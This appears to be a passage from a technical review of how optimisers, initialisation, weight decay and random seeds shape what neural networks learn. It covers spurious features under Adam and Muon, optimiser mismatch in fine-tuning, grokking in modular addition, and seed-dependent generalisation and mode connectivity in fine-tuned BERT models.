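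A hidden neuron that raises the score for plus and points 10 degrees above the first axis is on for 99.7% of the upper plus cluster and 95.5% of the lower one. Because these shares are close, the upward pull from the upper cluster and the downward pull from the lower one almost cancel. By the paper's gradient formula, the net upward pull is about 1/31 of the pull along the first axis.

Gradient descent keeps this ratio. Each step points only about 2 degrees above the axis, so the neuron gradually turns towards the axis and the second coordinate loses influence. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, discards the ratio and moves equally far along both coordinates, so the neuron turns towards 45 degrees. Other neurons turn towards −45 degrees, and together they produce a bent boundary. Gradient descent classifies the point (−0.1, 0.4), for example, as minus because its first coordinate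 is negative. Sign descent classifies it as plus, which is more likely to be correct because the point is closer to the upper plus cluster.

The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss whose gradient does not shrink as the scores grow. In experiments with a standard loss and a finite sample, Adam's boundary was again more bent, but its test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher.

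This explanation does not cover all earlier results. Shah and colleagues also tried Adam and RMSProp on their banded data, and both relied on the simplest feature as completely as SGD did. One possible reason is that they rotated their data at random before training. Each input coordinate then mixed all the features, so equal steps for every weight no longer meant equal steps for every feature. By contrast, each feature has its own coordinate in the example with three clusters, and the spurious clue occupies its own pixels in the image experiments. Bands may also be harder to learn than two clusters. The studies described here did not test these explanations against each other.

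### When the wanted feature is the stronger one

Dragutinović and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking with a different spurious clue. They trained a small convolutional network on all ten MNIST digits and added one bright pixel to each image, in a position that depended on the digit. To test the network, they removed the pixel or moved it to another digit's position.

With the pixel at its standard brightness, the SGD network relied on the digit alone for much longer than the Muon network. At the end of training, when the two clues conflicted, the SGD network more often followed the digit and the Muon network more often followed the pixel. The SGD network still followed the digit more often after a run ten times as long. Adam also did worse than SGD. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, the ranking reversed and Muon became better at recognising the digits. The ranking also reversed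 when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

A linear model with two inputs shows why brightness matters. Suppose the digit contributes an input of size 3 and the pixel an input of size c, and both predict the correct label. Gradient descent from zero makes the weights proportional to the inputs, so the digit and the pixel contribute to the output in the ratio 9 to c². Sign descent makes both weights grow equally fast, so the ratio is 3 to c.

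| Size of the pixel input | Pixel's share of the output, gradient descent | Pixel's share, equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 75% |

Gradient descent exaggerates the difference between a strong clue and a weak one, while equal steps reduce it. Gradient descent therefore makes the network rely less on the spurious pixel when the digit is the stronger clue, but more when the pixel is stronger. Muon, like equal steps, reduces the difference between strong and weak singular directions of a weight matrix, whereas gradient descent learns the strongest direction first.

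This explains why the two sets of experiments seemed to disagree. Vasudeva and colleagues used spurious features that SGD learned easily, so an optimiser that gave more weight to other features did better. In the experiment with a faint pixel, the digit was the easier feature to learn, so the same tendency was harmful. The papers also use "simplicity" differently. A single pixel is simpler than the shape of a digit by Shah and colleagues' measure, yet networks trained with SGD relied more on the shape when the pixel was faint. For Dragutinović and colleagues, simplicity bias means learning features one after another, from strongest to weakest.

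The explanation is most convincing when researchers can vary a feature's strength directly, as with the pixel. In photographs or text, nobody knows in advance which feature is dominant, and inferring it from what SGD learned makes the explanation circular. The linear theory also doesn't fully explain the pixel experiment. For a linear network with complete data, it predicts that both optimisers end with the same strengths and differ only in the order of learning, but the image classifiers still had different preferences at the end of training.

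Both clues remained detectable in the last hidden layer throughout training with either optimiser. The networks differed both in what they had learned and in how much they used each clue, as in the experiment with a retrained output layer.

### Sharing one solution across several tasks

The same preference for strong directions can lead a network to learn one rule instead of many separate ones. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a linear network that had seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. The task was always to map four items to four fixed vectors, but each input domain encoded the items differently. Each domain had its own input or output layer, and all domains shared a hidden layer. The network trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output domain.

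SGD and Spectral GD, a version of Muon with exact equalisation and no momentum, both fitted these 14 combinations perfectly. Only the SGD network also gave the correct output on the other 35. Its shared hidden layer had a rank of about 4, which matches the four items. The effective rank was much higher after Spectral GD.

This happens because a direction in the hidden layer that serves many combinations receives a gradient from all of them. Under SGD, it therefore grows much faster than a direction that serves only one, and once the shared solution fits the data, little error remains for separate solutions to correct. Spectral GD removes the shared solution's advantage by making all these directions grow at the same rate.

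The second task used a two-layer transformer and the numbers 1 to 8 arranged in a circle. Each sequence started at a random number and moved around the circle by a fixed skip. Starting at 1 with a skip of 3, for example, gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. The model trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and then had to continue sequences with a skip of −2. Training included both directions for skips of 1 and 3, so the model could have learned a general rule for moving around the circle.

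With SGD, the transformer predicted the unseen skip almost as well as the skip of 2 it had trained on. With Muon, it learned the training skips but did poorly on the new one. Adam and AdamW also failed. The SGD model relied mainly on one attention head, while the Muon model used both heads more equally. Neither stronger weight decay nor introducing the skips in stages helped Muon. Activating the weights in stages helped AdamW, which supports the idea that gradual learning matters, but the success depended heavily on the learning rate.

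SGD no longer succeeded on this task when the researchers replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers), added ordinary feed-forward layers, or reduced the size of the attention heads. Language models normally use cross-entropy, normalisation and feed-forward layers, so the experiment doesn't show that SGD would help them learn better general rules. It does show that losing the one-at-a-time order of learning can prevent generalisation.

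The comparisons also depend on tuning. SGD needed a learning rate five times larger in the transformer's first layer to learn the task at all. In the test with pixels of different brightness, the researchers compared each optimiser at the point in training when it best recognised digits without the pixel. A practitioner could find that point only with test images that lack the spurious feature, and these are often unavailable.

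All these experiments were small, and Dragutinović and colleagues' runs took minutes on a single graphics processor. The researchers point out that nobody yet knows how to train large models with SGD, because training becomes unstable. So there is no large SGD-trained language model to compare with those trained with Adam or Muon.

### Fine-tuning with a different optimiser

For language models, a more practical question is whether the optimiser used in pretraining, the long first stage on general text, affects fine-tuning, the later training on a specific task. Developers have pretrained most open models with Adam or a close variant, but have used Muon for some recent ones, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. Someone who fine-tunes such a model may therefore use a different optimiser from the one used to pretrain it.

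Qu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison using the 561-million-weight models they had pretrained with Adam and Muon. They fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia text, separately with each optimiser, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. The table gives perplexity as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning, at the best learning rate for each method. LoRA trains only low-rank additions to the weights.

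| Pretrained with | All weights, Adam | All weights, Muon | LoRA, Adam | LoRA, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.710 | 0.719 | 0.721 | 0.723 |
| Muon | 0.739 | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.719 |

A mismatch between the two optimisers raised perplexity and lowered the best learning rate, which suggests that large steps with the new optimiser damaged what the model had learned. LoRA limits how much training can change the model, and it reduced the rise in perplexity from a mismatch by 78% for the Adam model and 39% for the Muon model.

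The effect varied by task in Llama 2-7B, a larger model pretrained with Adam. When all its weights were fine-tuned for mathematics, the model solved 61.66% of test problems if fine-tuned with Adam and 57.37% if fine-tuned with Muon. With LoRA, the scores were 59.64% for Adam and 59.57% for Muon. On commonsense questions, the two optimisers were about equal even without LoRA.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, measured forgetting directly. They pretrained small GPT-2 models with AdamW and Muon, then fine-tuned them on mathematics, programming or following instructions. For each fine-tuning method, they tried many learning rates, saved the model at several points, and compared each version's performance on the new task and on the original kind of text. Fine-tuning with the same optimiser used in pretraining gave the best combination of learning and remembering in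 all these tests. Models fine-tuned with SGD could learn the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same improvement. For AdamW, the result also held in Llama-2-7B.

Their explanation starts with the inputs to each layer. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the extra loss on the original text is approximately proportional to the average of ‖ΔW·x‖², where x is the layer's input. This extra loss therefore depends on the layer's typical inputs as well as the weight change, and the pretraining optimiser influences those inputs. Models trained with AdamW had sparser inputs, with more of the signal concentrated in a few entries.

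Suppose an Adam-like step changes every weight by δ, up or down. The inputs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same length, but the step can change each output by up to δ for the first and up to 2δ for the second. Sparse inputs therefore limit the damage from Adam's steps. For Muon, this limit depends only on the input's length, so sparsity doesn't lower it. Liu and colleagues prove, under strong simplifying assumptions about the signals and the updates, that an optimiser from the same family forgets nearly as little as possible for a given amount of learning.

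The two papers' findings about LoRA are compatible. Qu and colleagues recommend LoRA for a mismatch, and it does reduce the harm, but in the table above, training all the weights with the original optimiser still gives the lowest perplexity for both models. Liu and colleagues found that for every LoRA model, some version with all weights trained by the original optimiser learned at least as much and forgot less.

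Fine-tuning a model with the same optimiser used to pretrain it doesn't remove that optimiser's other biases. The GPT-2 model pretrained with Muon began with a lower loss than the AdamW model on all three new tasks. After each model was fine-tuned with its own optimiser, the Muon model kept a clear lead only on following instructions. It was slightly ahead on programming and slightly behind on mathematics.

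Liu and colleagues suspected that Muon memorises examples before it has learned the patterns in them. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of ordinary text and text with the words in random order, which a model can only memorise. They then gave each model 128 tokens from a training text and checked whether it reproduced the next eight exactly:

| Optimiser | Ordinary text | Shuffled text | Final training loss |
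|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

Muon reached the lowest loss and memorised the most shuffled text, but reproduced the least ordinary text. SGD did best on ordinary text, so the difference can't simply be that it was at an earlier stage of training. With all three optimisers, the models began to memorise shuffled text only after some progress on ordinary text, but with Muon this began much earlier. The results fit the hypothesis about mathematics, but they don't establish that memorisation caused Muon's weaker result there.

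## Modular addition: a network that memorises first and generalises later

In the language models trained on ordinary and shuffled text, memorisation began only after some progress on ordinary text. On small arithmetic tasks, the order can be reversed. A network fits its training examples early, does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then quickly becomes almost perfect on them too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) called this delayed generalisation "grokking". Researchers have worked out in detail which general solution the network learns for one such task, modular addition, but they disagree about why training switches to it.

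### The task and the delay

Addition modulo P means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by P. For P = 113, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37. The full addition table has 113² = 12,769 entries. The network trains on some of them and has to predict the rest. It receives each number as a separate symbol, so it starts with no information that 5 comes after 4.

In Power and colleagues' most extreme run, a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took almost a million to get close to perfect. This run used Adam without weight decay.

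Less data lengthens the delay. In a task on permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the table available, removing one percentage point of the table raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make the median time five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. The network failed to generalise on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised, even when it had 95% of the entries.

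### Addition by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how they reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible input pairs. They trained it using AdamW with strong weight decay and used the whole training set at every step, so one epoch was one step. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs, long after training accuracy had done so.

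The trained network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/P. The network represents a and b by the cosines and sines of wa and wb, and combines them using two identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

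The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of P, which is exactly when c is the correct answer.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, each unit is a turn of 72 degrees. The number 3 becomes 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588. The number 4 becomes 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The first identity gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and the second gives 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the angle for 2.

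| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 possible answers, a single frequency scores the correct answer only slightly above the next best. At k = 14, for instance, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the highest-scoring wrong answers are different for each. If all five are weighted equally, the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4, against 5 for the correct one.

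Nanda and colleagues checked this description by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

### Progress before the jump

Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they used two measures to look for it in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, so it is low once the general solution works by itself. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it is low as long as the network can rely on memorised answers.

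| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | begins to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. In the middle phase, training and test loss barely change, but the network relies less and less on having memorised the training examples. The sum of squared weights falls during this phase, then falls sharply in the next, when the rest of the memorising solution disappears.

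Gradual changes inside the network can produce a sudden jump in test accuracy because the network adds the two solutions' scores and outputs the answer with the highest total. Suppose that on an unseen pair, the memorising solution adds 5 points to a wrong answer and the general solution adds 3 to the correct one, so the network answers wrongly. If these scores shift steadily towards 3 and 5, the network keeps answering wrongly until they cross at 4, then answers correctly. When the scores for most pairs cross at about the same time, test accuracy jumps.

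*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, calls grokking the setting where such progress measures have worked most completely, but notes that researchers usually derive them from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues' measures are specific to this task, took a lot of manual work, and don't predict when the jump will happen.

### Weight decay and the cheaper solution

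Once a network fits its training data, the gradient of the loss is small, so even slight weight decay can determine where the weights go next. In the two-weight regression, gradient descent from (3, 0) without weight decay stops at (3.4, 0.8). With weight decay λ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.1, the weights are again close to (3.4, 0.8) after ten steps, and the output on the training example is within 0.01 of its target. The weights then drift along the line of solutions towards (1, 2), the solution with the smallest norm. The output on the new input (1, 0) falls from 3.4 after ten steps to 1.88 after 10,000 and 1.02 after 50,000. If the correct output is 1, the model generalises tens of thousands of steps after fitting its data. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the same two stages in neural networks, a fast fit and then a slow drift among perfect fits.

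The drift helps only if the general solution has the smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it does when there is enough data. They call a solution efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. A memorising solution has to store each example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. The general solution already gets the additional examples right, so it needs no change. Suppose memorising takes 0.1 units of squared weight per example and the general solution takes 200 units for any number of examples. Both take 200 units at 2,000 examples, which is the critical data size. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both solutions, so it does not change the critical size.

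The general solution's greater efficiency explains why the network switches to it, but the delay also requires that the network learn it more slowly. In a toy simulation with one adjustable strength for each solution, Varma and colleagues saw grokking only when the general solution was both more efficient and slower to learn. When both solutions were learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. When the general solution was less efficient, test loss never fell.

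They then tested four predictions with one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113:

- Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights for the same scores as the training set grew. Networks that used only the general solution did not. The results varied considerably between seeds.
- A network that had generalised perfectly went back to memorising when training continued on a small enough part of its data. Test accuracy fell from very high to almost zero around a critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.
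- The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to where that fall happened.
- Near the critical size, some networks should end with a mixture of both solutions. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly did. One of them settled at a test accuracy of 83%.

The last result is weak evidence, because only six of 200 runs showed the effect and the theory allowed for it but didn't require it. Ungrokking is much stronger evidence, because the researchers only removed examples, so the network had nothing new to learn that could have overwritten the general solution. They also found the same pattern on several other tasks.

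### An early bias and a late one

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that training can prefer one kind of solution early and another late. They start with weights α times larger than some fixed vector, for a large α, and use a small weight decay λ. With weights this large, training begins in the lazy regime, where tiny changes in the weights' direction are enough to fit the data. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the weights to about α·exp(−λt) at time t. Tiny changes stop being enough when this factor reaches 1, which happens at

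t = (log α) / λ

After that, the weights change direction, and training moves towards a fit with a small norm or, in classification, a large margin. The larger α is, the shorter this switch is relative to the time before it. In the limit of large α, the network still has the early solution at 99% of that time, and before 101% it comes arbitrarily close to a stationary point of the late problem. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, infinitely small steps and a network whose output starts at zero.

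Both biases were already known from matrix completion. Lyu and colleagues trained a product of matrices on 5% of the entries of a 97 × 97 multiplication table, which has rank 1. Gradient descent fitted the known entries in about ten steps, with an early solution that filled every gap with zero. The error on the missing entries dropped only after about a million steps, as the solution approached the smallest nuclear norm. In a two-layer ReLU network learning modular addition, generalisation came later with larger starting weights and sooner with stronger weight decay, but training accuracy collapsed when the decay was too strong.

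The late solution can generalise worse than the early one. In a linear classifier built from squared weights, training first favours the largest Euclidean margin and later favours a solution that uses few inputs. When three of 100,000 inputs determined the label, the classifier memorised first and generalised later. When the data instead had a large Euclidean margin, test accuracy was 100% at first and later fell to nearly 50%, which is called misgrokking. Weight decay selects small weights, and whether those generalise depends on the data.

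### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' longest delay occurred without weight decay, so neither explanation can cover every case. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) also trace the delay to a start in the lazy regime, but they argue that the network can leave this regime without weight decay. If the network's random initial features suit the task badly, it can fit the training examples but cannot generalise until it has learned better features.

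The main example is a target that depends on the square of one combination of D inputs. Random features need on the order of D² examples to learn it, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. With a number of examples in between, the early, lazy solution fails on new data and the later, feature-learning solution succeeds. With far more examples, the lazy solution already generalises, so there is no delay.

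Kumar and colleagues controlled how lazy training was by multiplying the network's output by a constant, with larger constants making training lazier. Changing this constant alone could lengthen or remove the delay, both in image classification and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. The initial weights were the same size throughout, so their size matters mainly as one way of making training lazy.

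Three observations help to separate the accounts:

- Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It generalised late while the norm of its weights grew. Shrinking weights are therefore not necessary for grokking.
- Removing the delay by rescaling the output supports a lazy start as its cause. Varma and colleagues' account can accommodate this, because it requires the general solution to be slow without saying why it is slow.
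- Ungrokking favours the account based on efficiency. A shift from random to learned features gives no obvious reason for a network that already has good features to abandon them when it loses some data.

The role of weight decay also varies between set-ups. Nanda and colleagues' transformers didn't grok without some form of regularisation, whereas Lyu and colleagues' network still generalised without weight decay, but gradually. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent may have the same effect as weight decay, but more slowly. The two accounts mostly explain different things. A lazy start can explain why generalisation takes so long, and the general solution's smaller weight norm can explain why training favours it when weight decay is on. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025)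 still described the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

If lazy training causes the delay in generalisation, changing the initial setup is an alternative to training for longer. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a sign of poor initialisation and recommends starting with smaller weights or larger targets so that the network learns features from the beginning.

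### Muon and the length of the delay

The optimiser also changes how long the network takes to generalise. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) found that, averaged over several tasks and versions of the network, test accuracy reached 95% after 153 epochs with AdamW and 103 with Muon, about a third fewer. The paper attributes the speedup to the shape of Muon's steps. This would fit the theory for matrix factors, because idealised Muon lets weak directions grow as fast as strong ones, which should help a general solution that starts out weak.

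This seems to conflict with the experiment on numbers in a circle, where Muon learned the training skips but failed on the new one. In that experiment, the model was tested on a kind of sequence missing from its training data, whereas the held-out entries of an addition table follow the same rule as the training entries. Muon's equal growth can speed up the learning of a rule that the data already favour and still weaken the preference for one shared rule over several separate ones. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly.

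### Beyond small complete tables

Delayed generalisation also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression. But the image and language tasks needed unusually large starting weights and a little weight decay, so these results don't suggest that ordinary image classifiers or language models would show delayed generalisation if trained for longer.

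*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that much longer training could bring similar shifts in language models, which would be valuable as developers run out of high-quality text. This extrapolates from the arithmetic tasks. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on each of its roughly 3,800 pairs about 10,000 times before it generalised. A language model in pretraining is trained on most of its text far fewer times and cannot fit it perfectly, so it has no long period of perfect training accuracy during which it could move from memorisation to generalisation. A late change in a single skill could also go unnoticed in the model's overall loss. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) therefore looks for ways to monitor the move from memorisation to generalisation without a test set.

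Varma and colleagues mention a possible parallel in other transformers that first learned to use examples given in their input. Without weight decay, these transformers later replaced this ability with answers stored in their weights. The researchers hypothesise that using the input is the more general and efficient solution, so weight decay preserves it.

An addition table also has one exact rule, no errors and a limited number of entries. Varma and colleagues think the sharp jump depends on having two distinct groups of solutions, with nothing in between. Predicting text requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, each learned with different speed and efficiency, so even if some of them switch from memory to a rule, they need not do so at the same point. A critical data size measured on the table therefore can't be used to estimate how much text a language model needs.

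## One language model fine-tuned a hundred times: how the random seed decides

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, whereas most of the comparisons so far deliberately changed something such as the optimiser or the size of the starting weights. All 100 models had almost the same accuracy on new examples of the same kind, but on sentence pairs that require some basic grammar, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

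### A test that catches a shortcut

The task was natural language inference. The model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the pair as entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction (the premise rules it out) or neutral (neither). The training examples came from a large collection called MNLI.

A model can get many of these examples right with a shortcut, which is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The shortcut fails on pairs like this one:

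- Premise: The doctor visited the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctor.

The test set HANS contains such pairs, along with others where the shortcut gives the right answer. Contradiction and neutral both count as "non-entailment", so random guessing scores 50%.

Every run started from the same pretrained BERT weights and went through the training data three times. The seed determined only the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the examples.

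| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Of these: subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Of these: passive sentence misread as active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The best models could partly tell the two kinds of pair apart, while the worst answered "entailment" almost every time. A score of 55% does not mean a model was guessing, because a guessing model would also get only about 50% in the second row.

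The MNLI scores did not reveal this. On average, two of the models agreed on 93.1% of the MNLI examples, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815. The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure, in which all the models misread passive sentences. Looking only for differences between runs would not have revealed this problem, even with more copies.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine which one a run ends in. All these runs reached a good fit, unlike the small networks that got stuck at a high loss. McCoy and colleagues didn't examine the loss surface, but they published the 100 models, and other researchers used them to do so.

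### Mixing the weights of two runs

One way to compare two trained networks is to mix their weights, θ_A and θ_B, in different proportions:

θ(α) = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B, for α between 0 and 1

The loss barrier is the most by which the loss of a mixture exceeds the same mixture of the two networks' losses:

barrier = max over α of L(θ(α)) − [α·L(θ_A) + (1 − α)·L(θ_B)]

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, where a mode is a solution that training has found. Frankle and colleagues introduced the term in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019).

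A model with two weights, u and v, and two clues, x₁ and x₂, illustrates the idea. Its output is u²x₁ + v²x₂, and its only training example has input (1, 1) and target 1. The loss is ½(u² + v² − 1)², so the model fits perfectly whenever u² + v² = 1. The weights (1, 0) use only the first clue, and (0, 1) use only the second.

| Two perfect fits | Halfway mixture | Output on the training example | Barrier |
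|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) | (0.98, 0.14) | 0.98 | 0.0002 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

The barrier is clear between the two models that use different clues, and negligible between the two that rely mainly on the first clue. But it is highest in the last row, where both models compute the same function. Large networks have similar symmetries, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the output. A barrier therefore doesn't prove that two networks behave differently. It is also measured only along the straight line between them. All the perfect fits in this example lie on a circle, and moving along it keeps the loss at zero.

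According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers usually find linear connectivity between networks that shared the early part of their training, or after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats an experiment of the first kind. It trains one network for some time, then continues training two copies with different random choices. The copies end up connected if the split comes late enough, which can still be early in the run. Pascanu and colleagues describe recent work with a similar picture, in which training moves between basins during a short early stage, then stays within a single, locally convex region for a much longer one.

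The 100 BERT models do not all share a basin, though we might expect them to because every fine-tuning run started from the same fully pretrained network. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shared basin as the typical case for fine-tuned models.

### Two groups among the hundred models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, mixed the weights of every pair of these models in steps of one tenth and measured the loss on 512 MNLI examples. For each pair they recorded the largest barrier on any part of the line between the two models. A clustering algorithm then grouped models with small barriers between them. It had no access to the HANS results, but the groups it found differed on HANS:

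| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 88 | 12 |
| Average MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average HANS accuracy where word overlap misleads | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while the larger group takes account of syntax. Their conclusion is supported by a second part of HANS, which tests the shortcut that a premise implies every complete clause inside it. Under this shortcut, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". A model has to recognise clauses to use it. The models that avoided the shortcut tended to be in the smaller group, which suggests that they had not learned to recognise clauses.

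Group membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in the HANS scores, calculated from the averages and the variation within each group. Most of the remaining variance is within the larger group, where the standard deviation is 11 percentage points. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore overstates the result when it calls the division by basin essentially equivalent to the division by HANS score. The two groups also differ by half a point on MNLI. That gap is 2.5 times the standard deviation within a group, but someone with a single model would have no other scores to compare with its own.

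Two other explanations for the barriers seem less likely. The sharpness of the minima predicted HANS accuracy poorly. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering of neurons that would align the models and found none, so the barriers probably don't come from that symmetry. They can't rule it out completely, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers have further symmetries that can be used to lower or even remove barriers.

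Longer training probably wouldn't have moved most of the weaker models into the other group. The researchers fine-tuned another 100 BERT models to recognise duplicate questions and followed them during training. These models also formed two groups. Models near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. Curved paths with almost constant loss connect the two MNLI groups, as in the circle example, but training didn't follow them.

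The grouping also depends on the model and the training procedure. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, did better on HANS and showed no clear groups. The strong grouping in BERT disappeared when the researchers trained the output layer alone before training the whole network. Training only the output layer is a convex problem, so every run reaches about the same point before the rest of the network starts to change. This suggests that the output layer's random initial weights help determine which group a run joins.

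### Equal test scores and unequal behaviour in use

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in image recognition, medicine and other fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when the models behave differently in deployment.

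They distinguish this from cases where relying on a spurious feature raises the score on such held-out data, so training favours it in every run. For example, a model might rely on the ink that doctors sometimes draw around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. In an underspecified problem, a model could score just as well without the unwanted behaviour, and arbitrary choices such as the seed determine whether it learns that behaviour.

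In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on many more pictures. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on altered versions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in percentage points.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
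| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

ResNet-50's accuracy varied about 24 times as much across seeds on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was only weakly related to accuracy on altered ones, so picking the run with the best ordinary score wouldn't reliably give a more robust model.

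D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. A clinic with a new type of camera could therefore get a better or worse model than expected from the test scores, depending on the seed.

### Whether larger models vary less

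BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test. Its runs varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated pictures but more on pictures with altered contrast. The evidence from language models is also mixed, and depends on what researchers measure.

The average loss in pretraining hardly depends on the seed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of five runs of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.008. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten pretraining runs for each of five model sizes and concludes that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

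Single skills vary more from run to run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could continue a repeated sequence, using ten runs at each of five model sizes. All ten runs learned to do it at 160 million and at 410 million weights, but some of the smaller models never did. The skill appeared suddenly, at different times in different runs, when several attention heads learned the necessary patterns. Copying these patterns into an earlier version of the same model gave it most of the skill, so the main obstacle was learning where to attend. Larger models learned this earlier on average.

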